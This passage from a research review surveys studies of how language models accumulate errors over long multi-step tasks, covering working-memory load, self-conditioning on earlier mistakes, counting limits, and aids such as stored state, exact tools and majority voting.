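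All four models could write out their reasoning. When models had to answer immediately, none managed more than six steps, not even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Sinha and colleagues note that adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so models could in principle learn to do the single-turn task in one pass, and the six-step limit may not last. They therefore repeated the test on multiplying chains of 2×2 matrices, a task most theorists believe is not in TC0. No model could multiply even two matrices without written steps, though the models managed much longer chains when they could write out the steps. Because two matrices are too few for depth to be the obstacle, that failure shows only that these models had learned to do little without writing.

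### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing length of the text and the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they edited the model's previous answers in the conversation so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. Planting wrong answers in the record lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models without built-in reasoning. The researchers suggest that this self-conditioning comes from the same tendency that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way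 would continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They may have been trained to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the record, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to previous totals. They were apparently working out each total from scratch, which protects against bad records but takes more computation on every turn. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not protect Gemma 3 models from bad records.

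An earlier experiment in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found a similar dependence within a single number. Models predicted the last digit of a product more accurately and with more confidence when the preceding digits were correct than when they were wrong, even though the last digit depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with a simple formula. Let q be the error rate with a clean record, and let each earlier error raise the rate by an amount c. The average error rate at step t is then approximately

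q(t) = q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

With q at 0.5% and c at 0.02, the error rate at step 100 is about 3.6%, about seven times the initial rate. The formula is meant to aid intuition, and nobody has fitted it to data.

It's harder to say how often self-conditioning happens in ordinary use. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three tests of AI agents (systems that act over many steps) and estimate that agents kept repeating an earlier mistake in 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures. An agent can also repeat a mistake because it has no better idea, so these figures are probably too high.

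### Error rates that rise before any mistake

In some experiments the error rate rises even in runs that are still free of errors. Serval's task with the written count had 400 steps. At each one Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, also had to add two numbers and say whether it had seen the record's code before. Serval scored the skills separately, which turned out to matter a great deal:

- The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps.
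- Errors in handling the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% of steps in every part of the run.
- The rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. A second machine gave almost the same result.

The recognition task got harder over time. Repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late in the run, and the model missed 28 of the 160 that came after step 200. It also mistook new codes for repeats 39 times in the 3,740 steps after step 200, compared with once in the 3,860 steps before it. Repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognise late in the run. A memory limit would produce this pattern, but the length of the text, the number of stored codes and the distance to a repeat all increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

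Making a problem longer can also make its early steps harder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result: multiply by a number from one list, then add a number from another. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. In the first experiment, with 100 problems and 8 runs of each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 when it continued to step 48.

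In a second experiment, the model failed 1.8% of the time on steps 19 to 24 of the short problem and 13.4% on the same steps of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the same effect at lengths of 48 and 96, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new problem, starting from the correct value, its error rates returned to the level of a short problem.

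Measuring p on short problems will therefore overestimate it for long ones. A score below p^T may then be caused by the longer input rather than by anything that builds up during the calculation.

Zhao also offers a check that requires only repeated runs. If every problem has its own constant error rate, the chance of solving a T-step problem in both of two runs equals the chance of solving a 2T-step problem in one run. If the 2T-step score is lower, the error rate rises with length. Zhao applied a version of this check to data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Toby Ord had concluded from METR's success curves that an agent's error rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao showed that the curves can't support this, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant error rates would produce them too. The repeated runs gave no evidence of a falling rate, and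 for several of the strongest models they suggested a rising one. That conclusion assumes that the early steps of long tasks are no harder than those of short tasks, which was false in the chain experiments.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent-error formula fits badly on a range of repetitive tasks. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, including reversing lists, long addition and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts in all. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to some length and then fell quickly. They explain this with noise in attention, the mechanism that fetches information from earlier tokens. Each irrelevant token adds a little noise, the noise is correlated across the run, and the model picks a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy at length c has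 two adjustable numbers, r for the noise and q for the number of plausible wrong answers:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on chains like Zhao's, the fitted values give accuracy of about 99% at 50 steps, 81% at 100 and 49% at 200. A constant error rate that matched the accuracy at 50 steps would give 97% at 200.

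The formula fitted almost every case, including tasks where the prompt supplied the algorithm. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition but worked once the prompt prescribed a method, which suggests that the model had been using different methods at different lengths. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth falling curves, so the results are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism behind it. Still, they show that a plateau followed by a steep drop doesn't prove that the model ran out of room to store intermediate results.

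### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the baseline formula to argue against autoregressive generation itself. A slide from a 2023 debate reads "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page that reproduces LeCun's posts, includes his conclusion that training can make e smaller, but only a model that doesn't generate text token by token could remove the problem.

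The algebra is correct, so critics dispute the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) says that whether errors are independent and permanent is an empirical question. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens and that the rest are almost always right. Suppose 9% of tokens are key, and the model errs on 1% of those and none of the others. A 1,000-token answer is then correct about 40% of the time, compared with about 0.004% if the model erred on 1% of all tokens. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, accuracy still falls exponentially, only more slowly.

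Error correction has a much larger effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* classifies a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. In its example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of ending up beyond repair. If the model never repairs errors, 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, as the baseline predicts. If it has a 50% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, 73% are clean.

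In practice, models often fail to correct their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely noticed their own errors. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, some responses contained more than one answer, but accepting any correct one instead of only the first raised the average score by just 0.03 percentage points. Newer models have the problem too. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many turns, attributed 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to the long sequence of work. The largest group was mistakes carried over from earlier turns, and failures to recall earlier information were less common.

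Sinha and colleagues reply to LeCun with his own formula. The length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate, so each halving of the error rate doubles that length. Progress that looks small on short tests can therefore bring large gains on long ones. Recent models already differ widely. On two of the easier sets of procedures in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, with lengths from 5 to 95 steps, Qwen3-14B carried out every step correctly 63% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 99.3% of the time. If the error rate per step is constant, that is about one error in 100 steps for the first model and one in 7,000 for the second.

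## Separating the number of steps from the amount to be remembered

Larger problems usually have both more steps and a higher load, as the determinants did. To tell a capacity limit from occasional slips, an experimenter has to change the load and the number of steps separately.

### Changing the load without changing the length

Adding 100 numbers one at a time takes 99 additions, but the only intermediate value to remember is the running total, so the load is 1 however long the list is. An experimenter can raise the load without lengthening the task by asking for several totals. Suppose a prompt contains 64 instructions such as "add 3 to the blue total", spread evenly over 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 colours. Every version has the same number of additions and almost the same text, but the load rises from 1 to 16.

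The experimenter should ask for all the totals and count a run as correct only if they are all right. If the model gets each addition right with probability p, it succeeds with probability p^64 in every version, so a fall in accuracy as the number of colours increases must have another cause. The opposite test keeps four colours and raises the number of instructions from 16 to 256.

Asking for a single total would spoil the test. A person who hears the instructions once has to keep every total up to date, but a transformer can look back at the whole text. When asked for the blue total, it could use only the instructions that mention blue.

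The load also depends on the order in which the model works. To calculate 3×2 + 6×5 + 4×7, it can find all three products before adding them, which means holding three values at once. It can also add each product to a running total, which means holding two. If the model writes out its steps, the values are in the text, so the load becomes the number of written values it has to tell apart and find again.

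### Reaching further back

The experiments in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* come close to this design. Each problem starts with two numbers, x and y, followed by 5 to 95 steps that each add, subtract, multiply or divide two earlier values. The prompt contains every step and an instruction to write out the intermediate values. Across 15 open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights, average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Some of that drop came from responses without a readable answer, which became 25 percentage points more common.

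The researchers also varied the look-back, the number of recent results a step could draw on. With a look-back of 1, every step combines the previous result with y, so the model needs only two values at a time. With a look-back of 7, a step can use y or any of the last seven results, so the model may need any of eight values. Raising the look-back from 1 to 7 lowered average accuracy by another 24 points for the same number of steps.

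A capacity limit would produce this pattern, but a longer look-back also makes the arithmetic harder. With a look-back of 1, one of the two numbers in every step is y, whereas a longer look-back lets a step multiply two earlier results, so the numbers can grow much faster. The researchers found that larger values lowered accuracy. They also found that accuracy fell with length, from 60% to 34%, even on problems whose values all stayed below 100. Comparing look-backs on problems with values this small would show how much of the 24 points comes from the load.

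In the ten models that usually showed their work, the average share of steps completed before the first error fell from 46% at a look-back of 1 to 37% at 4, then stayed about the same up to 7. If a limited working memory were filling up, this share should have kept falling. The plateau fits better with the models having trouble retrieving anything except the latest result.

A longer look-back also means that some mistakes can't affect the answer. Every step matters with a look-back of 1, but with a look-back of 7, about 13% of steps produce a value that no later step uses. Final accuracy still fell as the look-back grew, which suggests that reaching further back is harder for these models, whether because of the memory load, the search or the size of the numbers.

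### Old values that interfere

In *Unable to Forget*, models read a shuffled stream of updates to 46 keys, such as the category "visual art" paired with one artist after another, and then had to report the latest value of each key. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates per key, which ranged from 3 to 400. All but one of the medium-sized models went from perfect scores to zero. Every extra update also lengthened the input, so this result does not separate the effect of interference from that of input length.

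The experiment with a fixed input length varied the number of keys to report. The stream always contained 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, for a total of 5,750 or 16,100 pairs, and models had to report the final values of between 1 and 46 of the keys. Accuracy again fell with the logarithm of the number requested. In a companion experiment, the stream contained only the requested keys and therefore grew with their number. The curves were almost the same, so input length had little effect once the number of requested keys was taken into account.

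This is better evidence for a limit that depends on load. The score was the share of values reported correctly, so asking for more keys didn't automatically lower it. The values were also still in the text, where a model could have looked them up one by one. But the prompt named the requested keys before the stream began, so a model asked for only two could have concentrated on those while reading. The decline may therefore come from dividing attention over the input rather than from storing the answers.

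Most wrong answers were old values of the right key. Telling models to forget earlier updates barely helped, but inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end did help. In the exchange, a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered, which made the earlier updates look like a finished task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates per key as it normally did on 30 to 45. The old values were still in the context, so the errors came from a failure to ignore outdated information, not a lack of space.

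With the same material, accuracy declined gradually when the updates were shuffled. When they came in a fixed sequence, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped to almost zero.

### One state and eighty rules

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and a table of rules determines the next state from the current one and an action. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, put the whole table in the prompt, with ordinary words naming the states and actions. On each turn, the user gave one action and the model replied with the new state. The load was always 1, and the value the model needed was in its previous reply.

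One comparison used two machines with 80 rules each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 50% on the machine with 2 states and 100% on the machine with 40. Qwen3-235B also did much better with 40 states. The load, the number of steps and the number of rules were the same for both machines, so none of them can explain the difference.

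Samiei and colleagues attribute the difference to the search for the right rule. In the two-state machine, the model has to pick from 40 similar rules that start from the same state, while in the other machine only two rules start from each state. This explanation assumes that models search by state. If they searched by action, the two-state machine would be easier, because each of its 40 actions appears in only two rules. Another possible cause is that the same two state names keep recurring in the conversation, each followed by different moves, much as a key recurs with its old values.

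The 50% score is also hard to interpret because Samiei and colleagues describe it in one place as a match with the true state and in another as a run without any errors. If it depends only on the state at step 50, the model may have lost track completely, since guessing is right half the time on a two-state machine.

### Thirty products in one sum

Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report a sharper limit. They tested seven models with 8 to 235 billion weights on nine kinds of algebraic difficulty. One kind, which they call working memory, uses sums of 2 to 200 single-digit products, such as 3×2 + 6×5. They told the models to solve each problem step by step. All seven models scored 100% on sums of up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30 products and was zero from 30 onwards. Patil and colleagues conclude that transformers have a hard limit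 on the number of results they can hold at once.

This test did not control for length. A sum of 12 products has 47 symbols and takes 23 operations, while a sum of 30 has 119 symbols and takes 59 operations. Still, a constant error rate could not take seven models from perfect scores at 23 operations to zero at 59. The paper's separate test of length also suggests that length is not the only factor, since Qwen3 235B solved more than 40% of plain sums of about 100 single-digit numbers but no sum of 30 products.

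However, the problems don't require a high memory load. A model can add each product to a running total as soon as it calculates the product, and the models were already writing out their steps. Patil and colleagues similarly assume that brackets nested to depth d require holding 2^d partial results at once, but a model can solve their example, 3+7\*(6+5\*(2+5\*(3+3\*4))), from the innermost bracket outwards with a single running value.

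A simple limit on load doesn't explain the results on sequential chains. Each step used the result of the previous one, so the model had to remember only one intermediate value at a time. GPT-4o mini solved every 4-step chain and no 5-step chain, and no model solved a 12-step one. Models that could handle 23 operations with 12 products therefore failed at 12 operations with only one value to remember. The numbers in the chains could reach 500,000, which accounts for some of the difficulty. A tight output limit would also stop models of every size at about the same point, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish unfinished responses from wrong ones.

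The number of problems is also unclear. The paper gives 50 for each level of difficulty, but 50 problems can't produce its reported scores of 17%, 25% and 67%. Those scores fit four to six problems per level, and another passage mentions 50 per kind of difficulty. The test needs repeating with more problems, a reported output limit and a version that prevents models from adding as they go.

### Tracking values without writing them down

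Models in the algebra tests could write out their work, but Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models almost no room to do so. Each prompt gave three people a starting number of points, listed gains, losses and transfers, and asked for one person's final total. The model had to reply with only that number, within 16 tokens. The models got 85% of single-step arithmetic problems right, but 32% of problems with 3 to 7 updates. Accuracy fell from 44% with 3 updates to 0.8% with 100.

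The experiment also varied the number of people to report on. Average accuracy was 29% for one person, 25% for two and 23% for four. A related test asked for one person's total after its first, second or third update, and accuracy was 53%, 36% and 30%, respectively. Accuracy therefore fell much more with two extra updates to the same person than with three extra people, even though the questions about four people involved twice as many updates overall as the questions about one.

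With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 answered all 60 questions about one, two or four people correctly when each had two updates. It got only 21 of 140 right when the prompt listed 10 to 100 updates. For this model, the number of updates clearly caused more difficulty than the number of totals, although four totals is a small load. The averages are less reliable. Hou and colleagues warn that their comparison across different numbers of people doesn't isolate capacity, because the number of operations and the wording changed too. Many responses also ran out of tokens. In a control where no update affected the requested totals, the models scored only 38% to 52%.

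Samiei and colleagues used a different method to keep the model from writing down intermediate steps. With a machine of 4 states and 5 actions, they gave the model two actions per turn instead of one, and accuracy collapsed. The model still had to remember only one state, but it now had to do two dependent lookups before replying, without writing down the state in between. The failure is therefore evidence about how much sequential work a model can do without writing, not about how many values it can store.

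### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, used a task with a load of 1 in which the text contains no record of progress. The model has to give the exact number of identical items in a row, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between. Dai and Fan tested each model on increasingly long rows and defined its counting capacity as the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. To estimate this length, they fit one accuracy rate above 50% for shorter rows and one below 50% for longer rows, and chose the dividing point that makes the observed answers most likely.

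The tests covered 205 models, some of them both with and without reasoning. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Capacity varied even between versions of the same model, falling from 622 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 133 two releases later. The median model stopped counting reliably after using 0.045% of its context window.

Accuracy fell too abruptly for random slips to be the cause. If a model made errors at a constant rate per item, the row would have to become about seven times longer for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. In these tests, accuracy typically fell that far when the row grew by only a tenth of the model's capacity. Depth can't be the obstacle either, since shallow circuits can count.

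The limit depended partly on the format. One model could count up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Still, in a test of 16 models and 11 formats, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the choice of format for 6%.

Reasoning made little difference to capacity when Dai and Fan compared 77 models with it switched on and off. The median change was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. In half of the models, the change was between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7. Sixteen reasoning models used up their 8,192-token allowance before they lost count. Raising the allowance to 32,768 for those models moved the median change from zero to one item.

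The same limit generally did not apply to other long tasks. Dai and Fan gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose counting capacities were 89, 115 and 352, three tasks with up to 320 steps: a running total, a four-state machine, and a pointer chain, in which each word leads to another and the model has to follow the links to the end. In seven of the nine tests, the models had not reached a limit by 320 steps. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 followed chains of up to 299 links, more than three times its counting capacity, and Gemini 3.7 Flash kept running totals for up to 276 updates, which is below its counting capacity.

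### Notes that can be matched to the input

Dai and Fan attribute the difference to whether a model can write a note that identifies its place in the text. In a pointer chain, each link has its own words, so a model can write down where it is, find that place again and continue. In a row of identical letters, a model can write "37", but nothing in the text shows which letter was the 37th, and the model can't mark letters in its prompt as a person would with a pencil.

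The models' reasoning fits this account. Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong counts. In 247 of them, the model listed items but effectively counted its own list instead of the row in the prompt. Some of these lists ran past the end of the row, while others stopped at a round number. Copying, which requires no counting, shows a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash copied the row exactly up to 448 and 420 items, respectively, and then added or dropped large numbers of items.

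By contrast, the much smaller Qwen3-8B never lost its written count in Serval's test. The records in that test were distinct and the model wrote the count at every step, so each number belonged to a particular record.

The table arranges the tasks by how easily a model can match its notes to the input.

| Task | What the model has to keep | Can it match a note to the input? | Effect of reasoning or writing out steps |
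|---|---|---|---|
| Points totals (Hou and colleagues) | One person's total | Yes, each update has its own line | Accuracy rose from 32% to 88% |
| Two actions per turn (Samiei and colleagues) | One state | Yes, each action and state has a name | Reversed much of the collapse |
| Objects that swap places (Dai and Fan) | The locations of four objects | Yes, each swap names its objects | Median capacity rose 4.6-fold in 13 models |
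| Overwritten values (*Unable to Forget*) | The latest value of each key | Partly, since old and new values share a key | Helped in one of four model pairs |
| Identical items (Dai and Fan) | One count | No | No median gain |

This also resolves an apparent conflict between the studies. Hou and colleagues found that no model got more than 10% of problems right at 50 or more updates, while Dai and Fan's three models kept running totals for hundreds of updates. Both tasks have a load of 1 and use distinct updates, but only Dai and Fan's models had room to write. Their models were also newer, so writing may not explain the whole gap.

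Written notes don't guarantee success, even when they are easy to find. The models in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* could write a labelled result for every step, but most still failed at 95 steps. Their mistakes included arithmetic slips, wrong choices of value and missing answers, which easy-to-find notes don't prevent.

### Adding a second task

Psychologists test whether two tasks share a memory store by having people do both at once, as Baddeley and Hitch did with their students. Dai and Fan applied this method to counting by putting another task before the row of letters and asking for two numbers, the answer to that task and the count. To control for the extra text, they used a grid with its answer already printed and a passage with a simple reading question.

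In the first round, with one scan per condition, applying a rule to a row of digits seemed to lower counting capacity by 36% in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 28% in Claude Sonnet 5. When Dai and Fan repeated the test five times, the effect disappeared.

Two effects remained. Following a pointer chain lowered Claude Sonnet 5's average counting capacity from 95 to 63, with almost no variation between scans, even though the model followed every chain correctly. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity by 19%, but its results varied too much to distinguish this from the 9% drop caused by a grid with a printed answer. Claude Sonnet 5 kept its count during the grid task but answered only 65% of the grid questions correctly, at a load well below its limit on that task alone.

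If all tasks shared a single store, any demanding second task should interfere. Here, which task interfered depended on the model, and the pointer chain had little effect on Gemini. Dai and Fan conclude that the evidence for a shared capacity is limited and that other kinds of interference could explain it.

### Which limit to call working memory

A model with a lower error rate can complete more steps without being able to hold more information, so the number of steps it completes doesn't measure its working memory. The length of text it can read doesn't either. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about sentence length. Longer sentences may only add processing, while human working memory involves balancing storage and processing at the same time.

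Counting capacity should have its own name because it measures how far a model can keep track of something the text doesn't record, and not how many separate items the model can hold at once. The model has only one number to keep. Dai and Fan call the underlying ability "task modeling". They found that counting capacity correlates with the task lengths that METR measures, even after controlling for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74 across 24 models). The correlation came from screening 66 benchmarks, and they present the idea that counting capacity matters for long tasks as a hypothesis.

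Overwriting tests measure resistance to interference, which may be what limits working memory in these models. Gong attributed the limit on the n-back task to difficulty reading items out correctly while others interfere, rather than difficulty finding them. If so, working memory in a transformer is limited more by how well the model uses earlier text than by storage, since that text stays in the context.

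The best candidate for a measure of working-memory capacity is the number of separate items a model can use correctly while the number of steps, the length of the text and the difficulty of each step stay fixed. Among these experiments, the fixed-length test in *Unable to Forget* comes closest to this measure, because it changed only how many keys the model had to report. The count of replacement rules in *Instruction Capacity* is also close and has a margin of error.

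Even that number depends on how much the task uses the items. Given eight replacement rules, GPT-4o mini applied them almost perfectly to a text with 64 different words, but made only about half the replacements correctly in a shorter text with eight different words, all of which needed replacing. A capacity of "eight rules" or "46 keys" therefore describes a model on a particular task, and experimenters should also report how often the task uses each item.

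## Giving the model notes, tools or repeated attempts

The tests so far make a task harder in one respect to find the point where the model fails. An experimenter can also take a task the model already fails, supply one thing it may lack, and check whether its performance recovers.

Each kind of help tests a different explanation for the failure. If the model recovers when a program stores the intermediate values and shows them to it again, it had trouble holding or finding those values. If it recovers when a calculator does the arithmetic, calculation slips caused the failure. If it recovers when it attempts every step several times and a program takes the most common answer, its errors were random, because a vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If it recovers when it continues from the current state in a fresh context, something in the old text was causing errors,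 such as outdated values or its own earlier mistakes.

A code tool is less informative because the model only writes the program and the computer carries out all the steps. A correct program shows that the model can express the procedure, and it is better evidence of knowledge than a description because the program has to run. It doesn't show whether the model could carry out the same steps itself, or which part of the execution was going wrong. If the program calls a ready-made function, it doesn't show that the model knows the procedure either, since a model can get a determinant from a library by knowing only the function's name.

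If the help makes no difference, the model may not have lacked what the help provided. It may also have lacked two things at once, or failed to use what it received.

### Supplying the stored values

In Serval's 400-step task, Qwen3-8B never lost its written count of the records it had processed. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In a follow-up with the same disruption, a program placed an exact reminder of the current state before each record. The count then stayed correct in all 20 runs, compared with 5 of 20 without the reminder. The reminder also worked better than neutral text of the same length, so the benefit came from its content.

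The program's reminder always gave the right count, so it both kept the value nearby in the text and corrected any mistake. The result therefore fits a model that loses track of a value as well as one that accurately copies its own earlier error. To separate these explanations, the program could repeat whatever count the model last wrote, right or wrong, and the experimenter could score each step against that count. If accuracy still recovered, the model's problem was finding the value.

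Notes can also cause errors. When Serval listed all the codes seen so far before each record, the rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes fell from 0.39% to 0.19% of steps. But the list made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, and sooner than a longer block of irrelevant text did. Scoring only whole answers would have hidden the improvement in recognising repeated codes.

Software for AI agents often combines stored state with other help. *SKILL.state* (2026) keeps a structured record outside the conversation, so the prompt stays the same size as the task grows. With this design, Gemini 3 Flash reached 94% accuracy on a 200-step warehouse task using 122,000 tokens, compared with 6.1 million for a system that accumulated its history. The design both supplies the state and removes old text. *InfiAgent* (2026) reports that storing state in files worked better than compressing the history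 into a long prompt, but did not improve the model's underlying reasoning.

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain that is even harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents, rose from 83.1% to 92.1% with software that stored the state, limited the context to the current phase, checked each transition and supplied written procedures. Better memory, better planning and extra knowledge could each account for some of the gain.

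### Computing MD5 one call at a time

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, supplied exact arithmetic and left the model to carry the state. They used MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint called a digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers, known as words and labelled a, b, c and d, and changes them over 64 rounds. Each round calculates a number f from b, c and d, and then

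new b = b + ((a + f + K + M) rotated left by s bits)

K and s are constants for that round, M is a piece of the message, and the sums wrap around at 2^32. The four words (a, b, c, d) then become (d, new b, b, c). A single wrong bit normally gives a completely different digest, so a model can't reach the right one by estimating.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with seven tools that performed the calculations exactly. A full run takes 196 calls: two to set up, three in each round and two to finish. The tools stored nothing between calls. The model had to make the calls in the right order, copy the four words from one call to the next and rearrange them after every round. The load was therefore the same in round 60 as in round 1. Pai and Xian avoided well-known inputs whose digests the model might have memorised.

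At the provider Fireworks, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. Another 71 sessions produced no digest, and counting them lowers the success rate to 20% (21 of 105). Pai and Xian exclude these sessions because they include aborted development runs and runs that looped or stopped early. The true rate is probably between 20% and 62%. Because only 34 runs produced a digest, the 62% also has a wide 95% confidence interval, about 45% to 76%.

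Nearly half of the sessions without a digest stopped within the first 24 calls, which doesn't look like a slow accumulation of errors, although a constant error rate of about 1 in 400 calls would give 62% success and about 1 in 120 would give 20%.

Pai and Xian had the correct value for every call, so they could find the first call that went wrong. They put that single error into a correct MD5 program and ran it to the end to get the digest that the error alone would produce. This let them separate the original mistake from the errors that followed.

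Because the tools were exact, every error in these runs came from carrying the state or following the sequence. The most common error was putting the four words in the wrong places after a round. Other runs skipped or repeated calls, or finished early, in one case after 172 calls. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, which no successful run did.

To study arithmetic errors, Pai and Xian replaced each tool with another copy of gpt-oss-120b. This worker model calculated each result three times in separate contexts, and a program took the majority answer. The worker's typical mistake was to subtract the wrong multiple of 2^32 when a sum wrapped around, and voting removed almost all such errors. Correcting the remaining ones did not fix runs in which the main model had already carried a word forward incorrectly. Arithmetic and carrying state forward were therefore separate problems,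 and the second caused most of the failures.

The state-carrying errors look more like the model losing its place than exceeding a limited working memory. It had only four words to carry, and it often carried them correctly for dozens of rounds. Its errors included putting the right numbers in the wrong places and skipping eight consecutive rounds. A more direct test would have a tool store the four words, so that the model only has to choose the next call. Pai and Xian propose something similar, a scratch store that the model can write to and read from.

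### Removing the model's earlier reasoning

Keeping the model's own reasoning from earlier turns in its context had the biggest effect in the MD5 experiment. With that reasoning, gpt-oss-120b could finish the procedure, but it failed on the same prompt and input when the software removed the reasoning. Pai and Xian conclude that the reasoning served as the model's working memory.

Their own control experiment points to a different explanation. They put the same reasoning, token for token, into the model's ordinary replies instead of the separate channel where gpt-oss normally writes it. The model still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Restoring the text should have helped if the model had failed because it lacked the information. The four words were also still in the record of earlier tool calls.

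Deleting or moving gpt-oss's reasoning removes notes, but the change in format may matter more, because it puts the model in a situation its training did not prepare it for. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a particular conversation format, and the model may call tools in the middle of its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, the model therefore needs to receive its reasoning back until it reaches a final answer, and a wrongly formatted prompt can cause cascading problems. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) likewise describes the reasoning as crucial for tool calls.

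The same weights also behaved differently at different providers. At Groq, only 2 of 73 sessions produced a digest, and both digests were wrong. Some providers accept the earlier reasoning when the software sends it back, while others reject it. Providers may also run the weights at different numerical precision. A limit built into the model should appear at every provider, so an experimenter who suspects such a limit should repeat the test at a second provider and report the settings.

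### A million steps in separate calls

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed much more of the burden. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

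GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, made each move in a separate call. The prompt gave it the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move with another disk. The model replied with its move and the new positions, which a program passed to the next call.

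For each step, the program collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The probability of completing the whole task is the probability of getting each step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model without voting would solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes about a million steps, about once in 10^456 attempts. With a required lead of three votes, it would succeed about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of solving the puzzle, it is 3 votes if the model makes an error once in 1,000 steps, 4 if once in 100, and 8 if once in 10.

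The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the researchers tried to remove answers likely to share a mistake. They discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

With k set to 3, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One step needed 18 votes. In two sample wrong answers for that step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

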